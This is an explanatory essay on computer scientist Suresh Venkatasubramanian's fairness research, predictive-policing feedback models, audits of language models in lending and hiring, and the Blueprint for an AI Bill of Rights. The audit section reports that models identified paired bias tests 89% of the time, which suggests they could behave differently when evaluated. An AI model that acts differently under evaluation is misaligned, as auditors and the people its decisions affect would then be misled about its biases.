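# Suresh Venkatasubramanian on rights-based AI governance and existential risk

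## His career and the position he defends

Suresh Venkatasubramanian is a computer scientist at Brown University and a co-author of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document that the White House published in October 2022. He argues that AI policy should start from civil rights and the harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring or the wrongful denial of benefits. He has also criticized advocates who prioritize existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

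Venkatasubramanian is concerned with automated decision systems, meaning any software that makes or steers decisions about people, such as whom an employer interviews, what an insurer charges, or which streets the police patrol. Many of these systems are fairly ordinary. Some run on large neural networks, but others use a formula that would fit in a spreadsheet. He came to study them through his work in geometry.

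### From geometry to fairness

He took his doctorate at Stanford and worked at AT&T's research laboratory before he joined the University of Utah, according to a speaker's biography from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. His field was computational geometry, the study of algorithms that work on points, shapes and distances, often in spaces with many dimensions. It is related to data analysis because an analyst can treat a record with fifty entries about a person as a point in a fifty-dimensional space, where similar people are near each other. In 2010 the National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award, a grant for early-career researchers, for work on the geometry of probability, which roughly means measuring how far apart two probability distributions are.

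His best-known work on privacy centers on the same kind of distance. In *t-Closeness*, Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) studied how to publish records about individuals, such as hospital data, without revealing anyone's sensitive information. Of the two safeguards then in use, k-anonymity requires every group of records with the same identifying details (age, postcode and so on) to contain at least k records, and ℓ-diversity requires every such group to contain at least ℓ well-represented values of the sensitive attribute, such as diagnosis. The paper's condition, t-closeness, requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute within each group to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table.

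Suppose that 1% of the people in a table have a disease, but half the people in one group have it. The group can pass the two older tests because it is large and contains both sick and healthy people. Yet for anyone who learns that a neighbor is in the group, the estimated chance that the neighbor has the disease rises from 1% to 50%. Venkatasubramanian received a test-of-time award for his privacy work in 2017 at ICDE, a data-engineering conference, according to CNTR's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, the biography on his research center's website. This work is related to research on fairness, much of which also measures how far an outcome's distribution differs between groups.

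He stayed at Utah for 15 years. According to the Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, a biography from his time in the White House, he had been interested in algorithmic fairness for almost a decade, which would mean his interest began around 2012 or 2013. Researchers in this field define, measure and reduce unjust differences in how automated decision systems treat groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* introduces the subject with a data scientist who has records of past employees, released prisoners or borrowers and has to predict how new ones will turn out. The data scientist can measure whether the predictions succeed, but it is much less clear what would make them fair.

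Venkatasubramanian worked out much of this on his personal blog, the Geomblog. In an October 2015 post, he argued that a learning algorithm is not "just code". In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rule, such as refusing a loan if income is below a certain figure. In machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure that searches through many possible rules and keeps one that fits past examples well, so nobody writes the rule that then judges people. People who defend automated decisions often say that a computer only carries out instructions and so cannot be prejudiced, which reasonably describes an ordinary program but not a learned rule. If the past examples come from managers who seldom hired women, a rule that repeats their choices will fit very well, and an inspector who reads the programmer's code line by line may find nothing wrong.

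A year later he was thinking about what to do when nobody agrees on the right answer. Venkat's *Modeling thorny problems* (2016; he shortens his surname online) starts from a Twitter exchange with Hal Daumé, a language-processing researcher and former colleague. Daumé had remarked that in ethics and policy "we don't even know how to measure" perfection. Venkatasubramanian answered that he thought of the problem as a partial order: "Measure better along chains and argue between maximal elements."

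The terms come from mathematics. In a total order, any two items can be ranked, as runners are by their times. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. A chain is a set of items in which every pair can be ranked, and a maximal element is an item that no other item beats. If hiring program B makes fewer mistakes than program A about every group of applicants, measurement can show that B is better. But if program C makes fewer mistakes than B overall and more about older applicants, neither is better on every count, and people have to argue about which to prefer. In the tweet's division of labor, computer scientists can show that some systems are worse than others by any reasonable standard, and the choice among the rest is political. A tweet is not enough to establish a whole philosophy, but this division is a useful guide to his later career.

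By then he was also spending time with the people who bought, used or fought these systems. From 2017 to 2021 he sat on the board of the Utah branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). His news page at the University of Utah lists an interview about school surveillance in October 2018, a visit to Harvard that December to explain machine learning to humanitarian lawyers, an Amnesty International meeting on predictive policing in May 2019, and an interview that July about immigration officers who ran face recognition on driver's license databases. In October 2019 he attended the first meeting of an advisory council on pretrial risk assessments for Philadelphia's courts. These assessments estimate whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again. Many are simple point systems that few people would think of as AI, but they can help keep someone in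 jail.

### A conference, and a legal idea

The research community he helped to organize now meets as the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT. (ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists.) The community grew mainly out of Hardt and Barocas's workshop *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, which first met in December 2014 at a large machine-learning conference. By the third workshop, in November 2016, Venkatasubramanian was one of six organizers and chaired the program committee with Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College.

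Barocas, Friedler, Hardt and colleagues (2016) worried in *CALL FOR PAPERS*, their invitation to that workshop, that complex models would let officials excuse a decision with "the algorithm made me do it". They asked for computationally rigorous work, but also asked whether there was any danger in turning fairness into a computational problem. They also asked whether researchers could define disparate impact in a way that went beyond the government's "80% rule".

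Much of this field rests on the legal idea of disparate impact, which covers a rule that looks neutral but burdens a protected group much more than others. It requires no intent to discriminate, unlike what US law calls disparate treatment, such as turning a woman away from a job because she is a woman. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. An employer can still defend such a rule by proving that the job calls for it, and the person suing can answer that defense by showing that another rule would serve the employer as well and do less harm.

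The 80% rule is a rough test for the first step of such a case. It treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold. The doctrine suits software because a program has no motives for a court to examine, but its selection rates are easy to calculate. Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors formalized the test mathematically in one of their early fairness papers.

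The workshops became a full conference in February 2018, at New York University's law school. ACM FAccT (2018) announced 17 papers, 6 tutorials and more than 450 people, including lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists. Venkatasubramanian handled the press with a colleague and served on the program committee. The ACM FAccT program also lists a tutorial he taught with Carlos Scheidegger and Charles Marx on auditing black-box models, which means testing a system from outside by changing its inputs and observing its outputs. For the 2019 meeting, ACM FAccT names him as a member of the executive committee, which oversees the conference, and as co-chair of the event for doctoral students.

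### The White House and two ways to write a rule

Venkatasubramanian had moved to Brown before going on loan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as assistant director for science and justice. He left on August 15, 2022, after 15 months, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science*. His team held panels with officials, companies, civil-society organizations and community groups, and the Blueprint came out on October 4. Friedler also worked at OSTP, as assistant director for data and democracy, and co-wrote the Blueprint, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sorelle Friedler*. Both had helped organize the 2016 workshop, and they brought its concerns into the executive branch.

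Venkatasubramanian told The Brown Daily Herald that there had been no real accounting "at the highest levels of government" for the ways these technologies had hurt people. He and his colleagues chose not to define particular technologies because people use different names for the same one. "What someone might call linear regression, someone else might call machine learning," he said, and a third person might call it AI. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, is more than a century old. A company could try to avoid a rule that covers only "AI" by renaming its product, even though the product would affect the applicants it rejects in the same way. The drafters therefore focused on how technologies affect people.

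That choice is the core of rights-based governance, which starts from what people are entitled to when a system affects them, whatever technology it uses. Capability-based rules start from the model, as in the European Union's AI Act, under which regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangers and report serious incidents. Licensing would go further by requiring a company to get the government's permission before building or releasing a powerful model.

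Rights-based and capability-based rules suit different cases. If a landlord screens tenants with a short formula that mixes up people who share a surname, someone can lose a home over a stranger's record. A rights-based rule easily covers that harm. A capability rule would not, because the formula is not a frontier model, the term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and uses far too little computing power to reach any threshold. Capability rules are designed for cases such as a frontier model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. While that model is still inside the company that trained it, it has not been used to deny anyone anything. A rights-based rule can still require tests before release, and the Blueprint calls for them. A legislature can use both approaches, as the same European law also regulates hiring and credit software according to its use.

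Much of the push for capability rules comes from people who worry about existential risk. Some of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, though plenty of people who fear extinction from AI have no tie to it. Plenty of effective altruists work on global health or animal welfare, but others give priority to existential risk because of its scale. With about eight billion people alive, an act that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and the figure grows enormously if one also counts the future generations that would otherwise never exist. The calculation is simple, but it is much harder to tell whether a given policy lowers the chance by that much, or at all.

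### Back at Brown

He returned to Brown in 2022 with a plan for a new research center. He told the student newspaper that computer scientists had used their ability to design things for narrow aims such as speed and efficiency, and that he wanted them to design for the benefit of society. He directs the resulting Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR). CNTR (2025) gives April 2024 as the founding date, but according to a magazine article that CNTR (2024) reprinted in part, Brown announced the center a year earlier. The center's stated mission is to center computer science on the needs of everyone, "especially those that technology has left behind".

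Some of the center's work is teaching. More than 20 students have helped build a handbook on socially responsible computing, and 267 people applied for the 14 places in its first summer school on AI policy. The school ends with visits to congressional offices in Washington. Other projects evaluate large language models and the governance of genetic data. By mid-2026 the center had 17 affiliated faculty, up from six. CNTR (2026) reports testimony during the academic year on proposed AI laws in Rhode Island, Maryland, Colorado and Connecticut, and the public launch of a portal that tracks and assesses AI bills.

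In June 2025 Venkatasubramanian gave a keynote at FAccT in Athens titled "Are we winning yet?". In the abstract (CNTR, 2025), he recalled that "we created FAccT as a space for rigorous critique" and said that critique now had to coexist with "operational pathways", meaning measures that an institution could put into effect. He added that large language models were upsetting assumptions faster than institutions could adapt.

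In November 2025 he and Serena Booth, a colleague at Brown, became co-chairs of the AI and algorithms subcommittee of ACM's US Technology Policy Committee, a non-partisan body that advises Congress, the administration and the courts on computing. Brown CS's announcement, *Serena Booth And Suresh Venkatasubramanian Co-Chair ACM’s US Technology Policy Committee’s Subcommittee* (2025), also names him as a co-founder of ARIA, a national institute at Brown that develops AI assistants. The National Science Foundation supports ARIA with $20 million, and CNTR says the assistants are intended for mental and behavioral health. He is therefore helping to build AI for a field where a bad system could do serious harm. In a paper for the National Academies, summarized in CNTR's *News*, he and his co-authors urged state and local leaders to ignore extreme hype about both the promise and the dangers of AI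 and to try the technology out carefully.

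## Theorems and simulations on how automated decisions go wrong

Between 2014 and 2020, Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors wrote a series of papers on how automated decision systems can treat people unjustly even when nobody intends it. They mostly prove results about simplified versions of hiring, college admissions or policing, and several papers also include simulations or tests of their methods on public data. The models in those experiments are now dated, but the proofs apply to a system of any size that meets their assumptions.

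### Detecting disparate impact from the data

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proposed a way to check a program for disparate impact using only its input data, which helps when an employer refuses to disclose its hiring program. Even a program that never sees an applicant's sex can favor men if other details, such as job history or hobbies, reveal who is a man. An inspector can test for this by training a model to guess each applicant's sex from those details. If even a good model does little better than chance, a program that uses the same details has little ability to treat men and women differently.

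The authors connect this test to the 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule, through the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates for men and for women. Guessing by coin toss gives a rate of 0.5, regardless of how many men and women there are. In the earlier example, an employer fails the rule by hiring 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Someone who sees only these decisions could guess that every hire is a man and every rejected applicant is a woman. Those guesses would be wrong about the 50 men who were rejected and the 30 women who were hired, so the balanced error rate would be (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.40.

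The paper's main theorem gives an upper limit on this error when the employer fails the 80% rule. Let β be the share of women the employer hires. To fail the rule, the employer must hire at least 1.25β of the men, so the two hiring rates differ by at least β/4. The balanced error is half of one minus that difference, so it is at most 1/2 − β/8. In the example, β is 0.3 and the limit is 0.4625, which is above 0.40. The converse also holds, since anyone who can guess sex well enough from the data can fail the 80% rule by hiring everyone they guess is a man.

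The test is weak when an employer hires very few people. If a company hires 2 of 100 men and 1 of 100 women, the ratio is only 0.5, but the balanced error is 0.495, which an inspector could hardly distinguish from a coin toss. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many women it does not intend to hire, which lowers β.

They also propose repairing the data so that nobody can guess sex from it. In their invented example, women average 550 on a test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair keeps each person's rank within their own group but gives both groups the same spread of scores, with an average of 475. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625.

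The loss of accuracy varied widely. On 48,842 records of adults' incomes, a full repair by sex reduced the balanced accuracy of predicting who earned more than $50,000 from about 74% to 72%. On 1,000 German credit records, a full repair by age reduced it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues later compared several fairness methods on common datasets in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2019). Results often changed with how the researchers split the data into training and test sets, and they concluded that such methods might be more brittle than people had thought.

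The repair also has a legal problem, because it adjusts a person's score according to their group. Since 1991, US law has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores on the basis of race or sex. Feldman and colleagues discuss *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their disparate impact, and the Supreme Court found that discarding them was itself discrimination. They acknowledge that any repair has to deal with this circularity.

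*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016), which Venkatasubramanian co-wrote, presents a technique for inspecting a model already in use. It measures how much a feature such as race affects the model's output through related features, such as a postcode. The auditor needs only to run the model on chosen inputs, without seeing its code or retraining it.

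### Why two fair methods can disagree

The repair makes sense only if the gap between men's and women's scores should not count. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) made such assumptions explicit in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They divided a decision into three "spaces". The construct space holds the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space holds what the decision-maker can measure, such as a score on a perseverance survey, and the decision space holds the outcomes, such as college admission.

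They call a decision process fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar outcomes. Nobody can observe the construct space, so checking this requires an assumption about it. One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the measurements reflect the real qualities fairly accurately. Another is "we're all equal", meaning that the real qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so any large gap in the measurements comes from bias. People who think that groups do differ by the time they apply to college can also adopt the second assumption, if they think the differences come only from circumstances, such as poor schools, that a college should not hold against anyone.

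Suppose applicants from group A average 600 on an entrance test and applicants from group B average 500, with the same spread. One college admits everyone who scores at least 600. Another admits the top half of each group, so its cutoff is 600 for A and 500 for B. If the scores accurately reflect how prepared applicants are, the second college is unfair, because it rejects an applicant from A with 590 and takes a less prepared applicant from B with 510. If the groups are equally able and the test understates everyone in B by 100 points, the first college discriminates, because it takes an applicant from A with 650 and rejects an equally able applicant from B with 550.

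Friedler and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Methods that treat people with similar measurements alike guarantee fairness under "what you see is what you get", but they discriminate if the measurements exaggerate the differences between groups. Methods that give groups similar outcomes avoid discrimination under "we're all equal", but they are unfair if the measurements are right. Friedler and colleagues also prove that no yes-or-no rule can be perfectly fair to individuals, even with good measurements, because every cutoff separates people who are almost identical, such as applicants with scores of 599 and 600.

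*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) objects that the real conflict is between the two worldviews, since a measure of individual fairness can also adjust for group disadvantage. That seems right and fits the theorems fairly well. Research can narrow the disagreement, for example by checking whether test questions work differently for different groups. Friedler and colleagues cite evidence that some verbal SAT questions do. But people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about which disadvantages a college should make up for.

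### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

In both of those papers the data is fixed before the decision. Predictive policing software can change the data it learns from, because a department sends officers where the software predicts crime, and the software then learns from what they record there. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modeled this process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) using an urn of colored balls, a standard device in probability theory.

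The model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, and the mix of colors represents the department's crime records. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. It adds another ball of that color only if the officer discovers a crime. The department learns nothing about the area the officer did not visit.

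Suppose both areas have the same amount of crime. The mix of colors eventually settles at a random level, and the odds of each level depend only on the starting balls. If the urn begins with one ball of each color, every final split is equally likely, so the department may come to believe that 90% of the crime is in one area.

Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want to send patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B 11/21 of them, or about 52%. If the urn starts with an even mix, the next new ball has about a 52% chance of being black. But once 52% of the balls are black, the officer visits B more often, and that chance rises to about 55%. The odds of adding a black ball are always 1.1 times the odds of drawing one, so the mix keeps drifting toward black. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of black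 balls approaches 100% with probability 1.

It can take an extremely long time to get there. With rates this close, the number of red balls grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number of black ones. An urn that starts with one of each would typically still be about a fifth red after a million discoveries. The drift is much faster when the rates are further apart. Real software may also discard old records, which leaves less history to slow the drift.

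The authors then simulated patrols in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most police records of drug crime, using those records and separate estimates of drug use based on public-health data. By those estimates, the area with the most records should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the simulated urn was updated only with crimes that officers discovered, it ended up sending every patrol to that area. Giving equal weight to crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. The authors also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, in that each one makes others nearby more likely. Its predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right share.

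Their correction is to ignore some of the discoveries from heavily patrolled areas. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the department drops 90% of the crimes officers discover in A and 10% of those in B. This cancels A's advantage from the extra visits. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the urn then settles at the correct 52%, and in the Oakland simulation PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the correct share. A department could do this without access to the vendor's code, because the correction only filters the input. But it depends on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search some people more readily than others, the correction may fail, as Ensign and colleagues acknowledge.

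### The trial in Los Angeles

A randomized trial in Los Angeles had more reassuring results. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) covered three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas. A lottery decided whether the map came from an algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers did not know which.

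The researchers found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two kinds of days. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on days when the algorithm chose the target areas. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on those days, but the areas the algorithm chose also had more crime. Arrests per crime did not change significantly in two divisions, and in the third they fell from 14.9% to 8.5%.

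This does not contradict the urn model. The software in Los Angeles learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims' reports. In the urn model, a system that learns only from residents' reports has no runaway loop. Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department uses arrests or discretionary crimes instead. The Oakland simulation used drug crime, and how much of that police record depends heavily on where officers choose to look.

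The urn model shows which kinds of data can produce a feedback loop, but not whether any particular city has one. The trial only compared arrests in one city under the algorithm's maps with arrests under maps drawn by human analysts. If the analysts' maps already led to biased arrests, the trial would not have detected an equal bias from the algorithm. It also did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The two kinds of maps alternated within the same divisions for less than a year, so any slow feedback would probably have affected both.

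The 2015 paper that first reported the trial's effects on crime also has a conflict of interest. Several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, and Brantingham and Mohler both co-wrote the paper. The random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

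### Explanations, recourse and the five traps

One popular method for explaining automated decisions uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The method treats each input, such as income or age, as a player and scores its contribution to the decision. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which Venkatasubramanian co-wrote, argues that these scores have unwelcome mathematical properties and do not match what people expect from an explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later proved that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, the method can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one.

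Even a correct explanation may not help someone change the outcome. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, define recourse as being able to get unfavorable decisions reversed and knowing that one can. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, and the car to reach a job that supports a family, so a refusal they can't get reversed can ruin the whole plan. The paper argues that people need this assurance to make long-term plans at all, which makes recourse valuable even to people who never use it.

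Venkatasubramanian does not think better algorithms are enough. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), which he and Friedler co-wrote, gives the reasons by describing five traps for computer scientists working on fairness. The framing trap is studying the software but leaving out the people around it, such as a judge who follows a risk score for some defendants and ignores it for others. The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting it does not suit, and the formalism trap is supposing that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the behavior of the people around it, and the solutionism trap is forgetting that the best answer may involve no technology. For example, the correction for patrol software can send officers to the areas with the most drug use, but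 a city might do better to send health workers.

### Recent audits of language models

Companies can now give a whole application to a large language model and ask for a decision. Auditors often test such models by submitting the same application twice with one detail changed. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this with real mortgage applications that US lenders had denied in 2023. They built 8,373 pairs. Both versions in each pair had the same income, loan and debts, but one was placed in a neighborhood with a large minority population and the other in a mostly white neighborhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area.

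Three of the four models denied the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the others. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. Among New York pairs in which it denied both versions, it cited "Other", a vague reason that an applicant can hardly dispute or fix, for 51.3% of the applications from Hispanic neighborhoods and 7.7% of those from white ones. Telling the models to ignore neighborhood demographics roughly halved the average gap for Llama-3.1-8B but slightly widened it for another model.

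These results probably overstate what a careful lender would see. The prompts stated the neighborhood's minority percentage and left out credit scores, so the models had less financial information. All four models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

Hiring audits have produced different results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. The one model from 2023 favored names common among white Americans by 2.12 percentage points, while every later model either showed no significant gap or favored names common among Black Americans. The largest gap in favor of Black Americans' names, 3.01 points, came from Llama-3.1-8B, the model that treated minority neighborhoods worst in the mortgage audit. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that passes an audit on one task will behave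 the same way on another.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five larger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups after correcting for the number of tests. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as any demographic difference they measured, and whoever came first had a small advantage. When asked what an openly paired request was for, the models identified it as a bias test 89% of the time, so the researchers based their rankings on disguised comparisons. Names are a weak signal of race, and the study could not rule out small effects in lending and triage.

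The gap of about 20 points in the mortgage audit would do serious harm if a large lender used that model with a similar prompt, but the audit does not show whether any lender does. Similarly, the urn model does not show how many police departments train their software on arrests. To find out how common such harms are, researchers need records from the companies and agencies that make the decisions. To compare these harms with another danger, such as existential risk from AI, they would also need to estimate how likely and how severe that danger is, which theorems about hiring data and audits of loan decisions do not do.

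## Documented cases, the Blueprint and its effect on law

The Blueprint argues mostly from cases in which automated decision systems had already hurt people. For each principle, Venkatasubramanian and his colleagues at OSTP listed such cases and safeguards against similar harms.

### What the Blueprint covers

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) applies to systems that meet two conditions. First, the system must be automated, meaning it uses computation to make or aid decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with people. Second, it must have the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. Rights include privacy and voting, opportunities include housing and jobs, and critical services include health care and government benefits. Web hosting and data storage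 are excluded because they do not influence decisions.

In an interview from the day of the launch, *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (Brown University, 2022), Venkatasubramanian said that a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in jail before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same. People can still disagree about what counts as meaningful under the test.

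The document then sets out five principles. Systems should be safe and effective, which means testing them before release and being willing to abandon any that fail. They should not discriminate. They should protect privacy by default and collect only the data they need. People should know when an automated system is in use and get an explanation of how it affected them. Finally, people should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a human who can fix a mistake.

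Each principle comes with a description of known harms, a list of what the public should expect from automated systems, and examples of laws or practices that already meet some of those expectations. In an interview a week after the launch, Venkatasubramanian said he wanted the examples to show that the proposals were not "pie in the sky" (Hendrix, 2022, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*).

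The Blueprint defines algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" because of their race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic. The definition includes disparate impact, and the word "unjustified" allows the kind of defense that the employer in *Griggs* failed to prove.

### From one harm to its safeguards

One of the best-documented cases comes from health care. In their 2019 *Science* article *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. At the hospital they studied, patients the program scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

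The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, without using race, and treated high costs as a sign of high need. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes, but one cannot easily get time off work and so sees a doctor less often. That patient's care might cost $5,000 a year and the other's $8,000, so the program would give the patient with lower costs a lower score. Black patients had less access to care on average, so the program underestimated their needs more often.

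Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of the group above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

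That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real program would have to predict. When the researchers trained new programs on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the program predicted costs and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. The program that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, who matter to an insurer trying to save money. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced one measure of the bias by 84%, but this test used past records and did not measure the care patients received afterward.

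*Algorithmic Discrimination Protections*, a section of the Blueprint by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, cites this case as an example of both harm and good practice. It recommends several safeguards relevant to the case. Developers should compare a system's results across groups before and during use, ask whether the quantity it predicts is a valid measure of what they care about, and let outsiders evaluate the system. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the cause only because they had both the program's scores and patients' health records.

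Human review did much less. Doctors made the final decision for many patients, and 19.2% of those who entered the program were Black, compared with the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced. An explanation would not have helped much either, because a patient who learned that her predicted costs were low could not tell what scores equally sick white patients received. Finding a disparity of this kind requires comparing many people's records. This matters because the laws that followed kept some of the Blueprint's safeguards and dropped others.

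### What a collection of cases proves

The hospital study shows that a harm occurred and why, and that the same bias existed in national data. Few of the other cases are as strong. Officials selected the ten harms listed in the section on discrimination because something had gone wrong, so the list doesn't show how common such harms are. Ten bad systems out of 20 would be a crisis, while ten out of 100,000 might call for a narrower response.

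More than 500 universities used a model that predicted which students would drop out, and it labeled Black students high-risk up to four times as often as similar white students. The Blueprint adds that "some worry" that advisers used the scores to steer Black students away from math and science, but it gives no estimate of how many students this may have affected.

The evidence for the Blueprint's policing example is weaker than it looks. The Blueprint describes an algorithm that kept sending police to neighborhoods they already visited because of a feedback loop. Its notes cite an investigation in which the news outlet The Markup examined real predictions, and a 2016 article by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Lum and Isaac simulated the effect of PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records, so their findings, like those from the urn model, did not come from observing a loop in a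 working police department.

A government can still reasonably require tests before it knows how common a harm is. Venkatasubramanian compared automated systems to drugs, cars and aircraft, which regulators check before the public relies on them. Mandatory tests would also supply some of the missing numbers, since every company would have to report its disparities. The cost would depend on how many ordinary systems the rule covered, and the Blueprint says safeguards should be proportionate to the possible harm.

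### The drafting and the critics of 2022

In *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, Lander and Nelson (2021) called for the Blueprint a year before it appeared, when they were director and deputy director of OSTP. They suggested that the government could enforce the new rights by refusing to buy software that violated them, requiring its contractors to respect them, or adopting new laws.

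OSTP then co-hosted six public panels, and Venkatasubramanian gave the welcome at the panels on criminal justice and social welfare. OSTP also received 130 written responses about biometric technology, such as face recognition, and met with civil rights groups and companies including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the staff also tried out draft ideas with federal agencies. Some colleagues in government had asked why the team was so negative about technology. He compared the safeguards to seat belts, which let people safely drive faster.

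The ACLU welcomed the Blueprint, but *Wired*'s Khari Johnson called it "toothless against Big Tech", as Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022) reported. According to its disclaimer, the Blueprint "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The US Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, warned in a statement in WRAL TechWire that the document "could handcuff America's ability to compete" and said it preferred voluntary frameworks.

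Venkatasubramanian replied that OSTP has no power to make laws or regulations. If his team had held out for a law, he said, the document "might never have happened". Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made a similar point in Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*. He expected agencies to do the enforcing and noted that some had started. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, had said that lenders must explain a denial even when an AI system made it. But Engler told Hendrix that calling an advisory paper a bill of rights was probably a mistake. Venkatasubramanian suggested jokingly that his team had discussed the title.

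The criticism about law enforcement is harder to answer. The appendix lists predictive policing and face recognition among the systems the Blueprint should cover, but the disclaimer says the principles do not limit any lawful law enforcement activity. Engler found almost no federal work on police use of AI and noted that nobody from law enforcement spoke at the launch. Albert Fox Cahn, who ran an anti-surveillance group, called the document "a blueprint for normalizing and accelerating AI surveillance" in Gizmodo's *Biden’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’ Sounds Nice, But That’s About It*. That goes too far, since the Blueprint calls for limits on surveillance and for checks on surveillance technology before it is used.

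Venkatasubramanian largely conceded the gap, telling Hendrix that the problems with police technology were well known, that there was very little governance of it, and that this was "still work in progress". OSTP could not bind the police because it lacked the legal power, but that does not explain why a non-binding document needed special exceptions for them.

### Federal rules after the Blueprint

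Over the next two years, the Blueprint's ideas were adopted in documents with more legal force. In February 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, reused the Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination almost word for word and directed agencies to protect the public from such discrimination. His main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, directed the Office of Management and Budget to set minimum practices for federal agencies and named the Blueprint as a source for those practices.

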